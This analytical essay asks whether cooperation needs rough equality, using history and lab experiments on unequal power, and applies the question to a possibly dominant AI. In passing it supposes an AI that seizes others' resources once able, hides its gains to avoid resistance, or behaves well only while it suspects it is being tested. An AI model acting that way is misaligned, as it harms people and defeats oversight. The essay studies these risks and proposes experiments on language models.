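The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It did not use them to conquer anyone or to force the Soviet army out of Eastern Europe. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the Americans and British flew in supplies. Some people wanted more pressure, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war.

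This is the best-known example of a country declining to exploit a huge military advantage, but the advantage fell well short of dominance. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe in response. Americans wanted their soldiers home, and few wanted to govern Russia. An attack would have meant heavy losses for a modest gain, so self-interest may explain the restraint as well as principle does.

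The United States also helped rebuild West Germany and Japan, which it had occupied and could have stripped. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry explains such choices in *After Victory* (2001). He argues that a state that comes out of a great war far ahead of the others knows its lead may not last. It can take what it wants now, or accept limits on its power within institutions that the others will have reason to maintain after it declines. Weaker states join because the institutions make the leader less likely to dominate or abandon them.

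Suppose that a leading state could take 8 units a year by force for ten years, but only 2 a year for the next thirty, once the others had caught up. Force would bring it 140 units in all, while an order that gave it 5 a year throughout would bring it 200, so it does better to bind itself to that order. If it expected to stay ahead for all forty years, force would bring it 320. An AI that expected its lead to grow would have no such reason for restraint. Even for states, the Soviet threat is a competing explanation of American restraint, since the United States needed strong allies against it.

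Long-lasting empires also restrained themselves. Rome usually left tax collection to local elites, recruited soldiers from the provinces, and in AD 212 gave citizenship to nearly all its free inhabitants. The Ottomans let Christians and Jews run many of their own affairs in return for a special tax. Both empires acted much like Olson's stationary bandit. But Rome also destroyed Carthage in 146 BC and sold the survivors into slavery. Looking only at empires that lasted makes conquest seem milder than it was, because the peoples whom conquerors wiped out left few records.

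### Wars between equals and unequals

War has generally been less likely between strong states and weak ones than between states of similar strength, which suggests that peace does not depend on equality. In *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), the political scientist Stuart Bremer compared pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and found war less likely when one was overwhelmingly stronger. This held after he accounted for whether the two were neighbours, allies, democracies, major powers or advanced economies. The difference in power mattered less than most of these factors, ranking fifth, well behind being neighbours. Bruce Russett and John Oneal later found the same tendency in data that included smaller military disputes, after also accounting for trade and shared membership of international organisations.

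Bargaining theory suggests why war is less likely between very unequal states than between near equals. When states are very unequal, there is little doubt about who would win, so the weaker side gives way. Near equals can each believe they would win, and one may fear that the other is about to overtake it. Powell has argued that war is most likely when a state's share of the benefits is badly out of line with its power, whether or not the two sides are equal. A strong state has less reason to attack a weak one that already has little.

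Researchers also disagree about how to measure power. The usual index combines population, industry and military size, but captures little of skill, geography or nuclear weapons. A ratio of two states' power also leaves out their allies, so a weak country with a strong protector looks as exposed as one with none.

More seriously for this question, such data cover only wars between recognised states. They exclude most colonial conquests, because the losers were not members of the state system. The Moriori and most Native American nations would not appear. The data therefore leave out many of the cases in which power was most unequal and the result was worst.

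These findings are evidence against the claim that peace requires equality, but not against the claim that fair cooperation does. The data count a state as at peace whether it was never threatened or handed over a province without a fight. Spirling's treaties show that peace can become less fair, since their terms grew harsher well before battles outnumbered treaties. Bremer's result may reassure someone who worries only about a war with AI, but it doesn't show what people would have to give up to avoid one.

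### How foragers restrain a bully

Small societies have kept individuals roughly equal without a government. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that many foraging bands are egalitarian because their members watch for anyone who tries to dominate the others and act together to stop him. They begin with criticism and ridicule, may then disobey him or move away, and in extreme cases kill him. Boehm calls this a *reverse dominance hierarchy* because the rank and file dominate the would-be leader.

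Weapons helped make this possible. A strong man may win every fistfight, but a poisoned arrow or a spear thrown in the dark can kill him as easily as anyone else. The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded a case among the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa in which members of a community killed a man who had murdered several people. They shot him with arrows, and men and women then stabbed him with spears so that they all shared responsibility. Hobbes likewise argued that the weak can kill the strong through secret attacks or alliances.

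The California gold rush is a later example of weapons making people more equal. Kades describes a study by the economist John Umbeck, who found that armed miners with no government to restrain them rarely fought. Because guns made them about equally dangerous, Umbeck expected their rules to give each man land of about equal value, and he found that they did. But this equality did not protect California's Native people, whom many miners killed or drove off their land.

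Boehm's evidence comes mostly from recent foragers, so it cannot show directly how people lived in the distant past. Some foragers, such as those of the Pacific Northwest coast, had chiefs and slaves, and women in egalitarian bands often had less say than men. But his account shows that cooperation can survive large differences in individual strength if weaker people can easily band together and have a weapon that works against the strongest. An AI that ran on thousands of computers would have no single body to ambush. People could still cut its electricity or connections, but only if they noticed the danger together and could live without the systems they switched off.

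### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Most conquerors needed the people they conquered. Spain gave its colonists the right to tribute and forced labour from Native communities, so the colonists had reason to keep workers alive, however badly they treated them. Kades suggests that the French got on better with Native Americans than the British did because they wanted furs, which Native trappers were best at supplying, while the British wanted farmland. An AI that could do all its own work would be more like the British farmers, so the North American record may be a better guide than that of the long-lived empires.

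Conquerors also needed followers. Cortés disabled his ships partly to stop his men from sailing home, and every emperor had to pay an army that might back someone else. Copies of a single AI might never desert. Human rulers also die. Alexander the Great's generals divided his empire among themselves soon after his death in 323 BC. An AI would not have to give up power through death, so its victims could not count on outliving it.

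Above all, none of these powers was stronger than everyone else combined. Athens faced Sparta, Spain faced European rivals, and even the United States had to consider other powers in 1945. The nearest case to complete dominance was a local one, on the Chatham Islands, where nobody nearby could help the Moriori and their conquerors held them as slaves for almost thirty years. British officials in New Zealand ended the slavery in the 1860s. In 1870, a court awarded the conquerors ownership of more than nine-tenths of the land.

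## What experiments with people and AI systems show

Historical cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much unequal power contributed to the outcome. In a laboratory, an experimenter can give one player more wealth, higher pay or the power to punish more harshly, and keep everything else the same. The inequalities in these experiments are mild compared with dominance, but the results can show whether cooperation needs rough equality.

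### Unequal wealth in a common project

In *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues studied a *public goods game*. Each player gets a fixed number of tokens every round and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies each contribution by the contributor's *productivity* and divides the pot equally among the players, however much each put in.

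With two players and a productivity of 1.6, a contributed token becomes 1.6 tokens, and each player gets 0.8. The contributor loses 0.2 and the other player gains 0.8, so each token works like a donation game with c = 0.2 and b = 0.8. Two players with the same number of tokens can sustain full cooperation, in which both always contribute everything, when w is at least 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

Suppose one player gets 75 tokens a round and the other 25. If both contribute everything, the richer player gives up 0.2 × 75 = 15 and receives 0.8 × 25 = 20, so w must be at least 0.75. With 80 tokens against 20, the richer player gives up 16 to receive 16, and beyond that no w is high enough. Hauser and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has such a limit. The richer player is the first to lose the incentive to cooperate because the poorer one has too little to offer. For the same reason, the strong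 player has the harder condition to meet in Colnaghi and colleagues' formula.

Differences in productivity can reverse this. A player with a productivity of 1.9 loses 0.05 on each token contributed and gives the other player 0.95, while one with a productivity of 1.3 loses 0.35 and gives 0.65. If two such players have equal endowments, full cooperation requires a w of at least 0.37. If the more productive player has 69% of the tokens, a w of 0.17 is enough. Full cooperation remains possible until that player has more than about 93%.

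Hauser and colleagues tested these predictions on 436 people recruited online, who played in pairs for at least 20 rounds. In the table, the required w follows from their condition for full cooperation. The last two columns show what the pairs did. The surplus is what the pair gained by contributing, as a percentage of its tokens.

| Tokens | Productivity | w must be at least | Share contributed | Surplus |
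|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | 72% | 43% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | 49% | 29% |
| 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | 73% | 44% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | 74% | 55% |
| 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | No value is enough | 46% | 23% |

The pairs did best when the more productive player was also the richer one, and worst when the less productive player was richer, so inequality could help or hurt. In the second row, the richer player had little to lose if cooperation broke down, because they finished an average round with 78.8 tokens, only 3.8 more than if nobody had contributed. The poorer player's 25 tokens became 50.6.

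In the last row, full cooperation was not an equilibrium, yet people still contributed almost half their tokens. In about one round in eight, both players put in 25 tokens, which was everything the poorer player had and a third of what the richer one had. Each gained 15 tokens from this smaller deal.

Such deals are also possible under extreme inequality, where the proof rules out only full cooperation. Suppose both players have a productivity of 1.6, one has 90 tokens, and the other has 10. Full cooperation is impossible, but if each contributes 10, each gains 6, and a w of 0.25 is enough to sustain this. In Hauser and colleagues' simulations, cooperation also failed when one player had nearly everything, but players could contribute only a few fixed fractions of their tokens, such as a third or two thirds, so a very rich player could not choose a contribution small enough for the poor one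 to match. The experiment allowed any whole number of tokens, but it never gave one player more than three times as many as the other.

Other experiments on unequal wealth have had mixed results. According to *Fairness views and cooperation under varying levels of economic inequality*, several found lower contributions in unequal groups, and one found significantly lower contributions under strong inequality than under weak inequality. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, found that inequality can raise a group's total payoff when returns grow in proportion to contributions, but lowers it when the return depends on reaching a threshold, as with a flood wall that is useless until it is finished.

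### Unequal pay for the same choices

People may also stop cooperating because they dislike getting less than their partner. In *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud (2007) had 54 students at the University of Bonn play 40 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. In one version, each player earned 12 for mutual cooperation, 6 for mutual defection and 18 for defecting against a cooperator, who got nothing. In another, both players earned two thirds of these amounts. In a third, one player was on the higher scale and the other on the lower.

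Students cooperated 59% of the time when both were on the higher pay scale, 70% when both were on the lower one, and 39% when their pay was unequal. Seven of the nine low-paid pairs and four of the nine high-paid pairs kept up mutual cooperation for more than 20 rounds in a row, compared with one of the nine unequal pairs.

Self-interest does not explain this drop. Cutting all of a player's payoffs by a third changes neither which choice pays best nor how patient the player must be. Against a partner who never forgives a defection, cooperation pays when w is above 0.5 on either scale. (Strictly, the students should have defected throughout, because they knew that the game would last 40 rounds.)

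The low-paid player also had more power to hurt the other, at least in money. If the two were cooperating, a defection by the low-paid player cost the well-paid one 12, while a defection by the well-paid player cost the low-paid one only 8.

A more likely cause is that people compared their earnings. After a round of mutual cooperation, the low-paid player defected alone nine times and the well-paid player twice. These counts are too small to prove much, but they fit earlier research that Beckenkamp and colleagues review. In a 1973 experiment by Sheposh and Gallo, low-paid players cooperated 25% of the time and well-paid ones 37%. Talley found in 1974 that telling players about each other's payoffs increased cooperation when pay was equal and reduced it when pay was unequal. However, Schellenberg found no significant difference between equal and unequal games in an older experiment.

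The students could have earned an equal average of 9 a round if the low-paid player had defected every fourth round while the other always cooperated. No pair did this, although one settled into taking turns defecting, which gave the players averages of 9 and 6. The students could not talk to each other, and an arrangement this complicated is hard to convey through moves alone.

The order of play may help players with unequal payoffs cooperate. *Asymmetric payoffs in simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma games* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2007) also found that unequal payoffs reduced cooperation when both players moved at the same time. When they moved in turn, cooperation was highest if the disadvantaged player went first.

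If these results carry over to dealings with AI, people might be more likely than the AI to refuse an unequal deal. An AI that did not compare itself with others would not reject a deal for being unequal, but people might turn down an offer that would leave them better off because the AI's share was so much larger. That could be a serious mistake if the AI were dominant, though with a weaker AI, a reputation for refusing bad deals could win people better terms.

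### Unequal power to punish

A few experiments have directly varied people's power to hurt each other. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015), 120 people played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 50 rounds. After each round, either player could pay one unit to punish the other. A weak player's punishment cost the target one unit, and a strong player's cost four. Everyone played one game with a partner of the same type and one with a partner of the other type.

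The table shows how often players cooperated, leaving out rounds in which either player chose not to take part.

| | With a weak partner | With a strong partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak player** | 70% | 77% |
| **Strong player** | 78% | 84% |

Pairs of one strong and one weak player cooperated more than two weak players and less than two strong ones, at almost exactly the average of the two equal pairings. If cooperation depended on equality, these mixed pairs should have cooperated least. Players' cooperation seems to have depended instead on how much harm their partner could do, whether or not they could do the same in return.

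Strong players took little advantage of weak ones. They cooperated with weak partners somewhat less often than with other strong players, but about as often as those weak partners cooperated with them. But weak players were less content than the table suggests. They sat out 19% of rounds against strong partners, compared with 12% against other weak players.

Punishment itself did not make people cooperate. When a weak player defected against a cooperative partner, punishment had no clear effect on the player's next move. Between two strong players, it seemed to reduce cooperation. A defector returned to cooperation 71% of the time if the partner let the defection pass, but only 22% of the time if the partner punished it. Players chose when to punish, though, so they may have punished the most stubborn defectors.

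People may have cooperated with strong partners because they feared punishment, even though actual punishment made them angry. That would explain both findings, but the experiment could not separate the effect of the threat from the effect of punishment itself. If the threat works only until someone carries it out, peace that depends on it would be fragile.

In an experiment by Bone and colleagues, when a strong partner punished weak players and then cooperated, the weak players retaliated about a fifth of the time they had the chance. Bone and colleagues had expected them to accept punishment from strong players. Nobody retaliated in this way against a weak partner. A strong party could therefore be wrong to expect weaker people to give in because resistance is unprofitable.

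One possible explanation for these results was that players could only cooperate or defect, so someone who already meant to cooperate could not respond to punishment by cooperating more. *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016) addressed this in a new experiment, also with 120 people, by letting each player choose how long to cooperate, from zero to five seconds. Each second of joint cooperation earned both players one unit, and whoever stopped first got a bonus of six. A strong player's punishment now took six units from the target, enough to cancel the bonus.

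For example, if one player chose four seconds and the other chose five, the first earned 10 and the second earned 4. If the second player was strong and punished the first, the first finished with 4 and the second with 3. If both had chosen five seconds, each would have earned 8. Punishment from strong players still did not increase cooperation. As before, strong and weak players both cooperated more with strong partners, and in mixed pairs they cooperated equally.

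A public goods experiment supports the finding that inequality made little difference, but not the finding that punishment failed. Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, compared groups in which some members could punish more effectively than others with groups in which everyone was equal. When the average power to punish was the same, the unequal groups cooperated as much as the equal ones. Strong members contributed about as much as the others but punished more and earned more. People who had contributed little gave more after being punished.

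Retaliation may explain the difference. Nikiforakis and colleagues did not tell players who had punished them, so nobody could take revenge. Punishment in a group may also seem more legitimate than punishment by a partner who gains from it. Either explanation would be a reason to prefer courts, or many parties acting together, to threats from a single strong player.

None of these experiments tested how far a strong player would go in exploiting a weak one. Bone and colleagues let players sit out any round so that nobody could force a partner into a relationship worse than having none, which rules out tribute. They describe another experiment in which senior workers could propose large investments to junior ones and punish those who refused. The junior workers did not obey when they knew the senior workers were exploiting them, but they complied more often when they had incomplete information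 about the senior workers' earnings. An AI that could hide how much it was gaining might similarly meet less resistance.

### When people can steal

Studying seizure requires a different kind of experiment, in which players can take what others have. In *An experimental investigation of Hobbesian jungles* (2008), the economists Benjamin Powell and Bart Wilson created a laboratory version of Hobbes's state of nature to see how efficient an economy people could build without a government. They also examined Buchanan's conjecture that everyone would agree to a social contract against theft.

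Alliances of the kind Hobbes described do not always bring peace. In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, Smith, Skarbek and Wilson gave people a resource they could use to earn money, plunder others or defend themselves. Some could also form groups and pool their resources. The groups did not increase cooperation and may have made conflict worse. People can also attack with resources they pooled for defence, so an alliance against a powerful AI might frighten those outside it too.

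People given the same opportunity to steal behave differently. *Security of Property as a Public Good* (2012) compares people in Austria, Mexico, Mongolia, South Korea and the United States. Those from countries with more trust, or where people felt safer, were more likely to refrain from theft at first and to put more of their resources into production. This is evidence that payoffs alone are not enough to predict theft. It is also a reason for caution about AI, since even groups of people, who have much more in common with one another than with an AI, behaved differently under the same rules.

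### What the laboratory leaves out

The participants had little money at stake. In Hauser and colleagues' experiment, the average bonus was $1.70, and someone who could earn a few cents by cheating may easily decide that the money isn't worth feeling mean. The results therefore provide little evidence of how much people would give up to treat a weaker party well when much more is at stake.

No player in these experiments could eliminate a partner and keep the partner's wealth. The closest equivalent was bankruptcy in the 2015 experiment by Bone and colleagues. Each player began with 75 units, and if either partner ran out, both missed the remaining rounds. A strong player could bankrupt a weak one, but would then lose all future gains from cooperation. Only three of the 120 players went bankrupt, two of them weak players with strong partners.

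Letting a strong player pay 10 units in the first round to end the game and take the partner's 75 would be a small change to the rules, but it would make the experiment much closer to the case of a dominant AI. The strong player would gain 65 units this way, compared with 50 from 50 rounds of mutual cooperation. A player who cared only about money and expected about 50 rounds would therefore seize the partner's units at once. Strong players in the actual experiment cooperated about as much as weak ones, but they did not have this option, so the result does not show what they would have done with it.

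The experiments are more informative about parties of unequal strength who still need each other than about parties who don't. They count against the claim that every large inequality ruins cooperation, because a fourfold advantage in punishment did not ruin it, and a threefold advantage in wealth helped when the richer player was also more productive. They cannot show at what point a stronger party would do better by taking everything.

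### Testing AI systems in the same games

All the players in these experiments were people, but researchers have also had language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, play repeated games. Their choices could be better evidence about AI than any amount of data from people, but only if we can tell why the models made them.

Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about these games. A model might recognise a prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs and repeat the standard advice to cooperate first and answer defection with defection. Its choices would then reflect the literature on Axelrod's tournaments, and would reveal much less about how it would act when it controlled something valuable. Experimenters can reduce this problem by using unfamiliar payoffs and disguising the game, for instance as a dispute between two warehouses over shared lorries.

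Varying w, the chance of another round, would show whether a model's cooperation depends on expecting future rounds. With Axelrod's payoffs and a partner who retaliates, the theory of repeated games predicts that a self-interested player will cooperate at w = 0.9 and defect at w = 0.1. It would be worrying if a model did the same, because it might also defect against people who could no longer retaliate.

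A model that cooperated at every value of w would be harder to interpret. It might care about its partner, follow a rule against cheating, or fail to work out that it could gain by cheating. Researchers could narrow this down by pairing it with a partner that cooperates whatever the model does, and telling the model so. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the model would get 3 a round by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If it understood these payoffs and still cooperated, fear of the partner's response could not be the reason, although it might want to impress whoever was watching.

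Results also depend on who the partner is. Two copies of one model may cooperate because they reason alike, which is weak evidence of how either would treat a person or a different model. Adami and Hintze's tagged players cooperated with their own kind but kept holding down everyone else's score. A test of whether AI would treat people fairly therefore needs partners that the model does not classify as its own kind.

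The most relevant experiment would give one model more power than the others. Researchers could first let it impose larger fines, then take other players' resources, and finally remove players from the game and keep what they had. If it stopped cooperating as soon as it could impose larger fines, that would support the view that cooperation needs rough equality. If it stopped only when removing players became profitable, that would suggest that dominance, rather than inequality alone, ends cooperation. Continued cooperation even then would be encouraging, but a model that suspected it was being tested might behave well only until it had real power.
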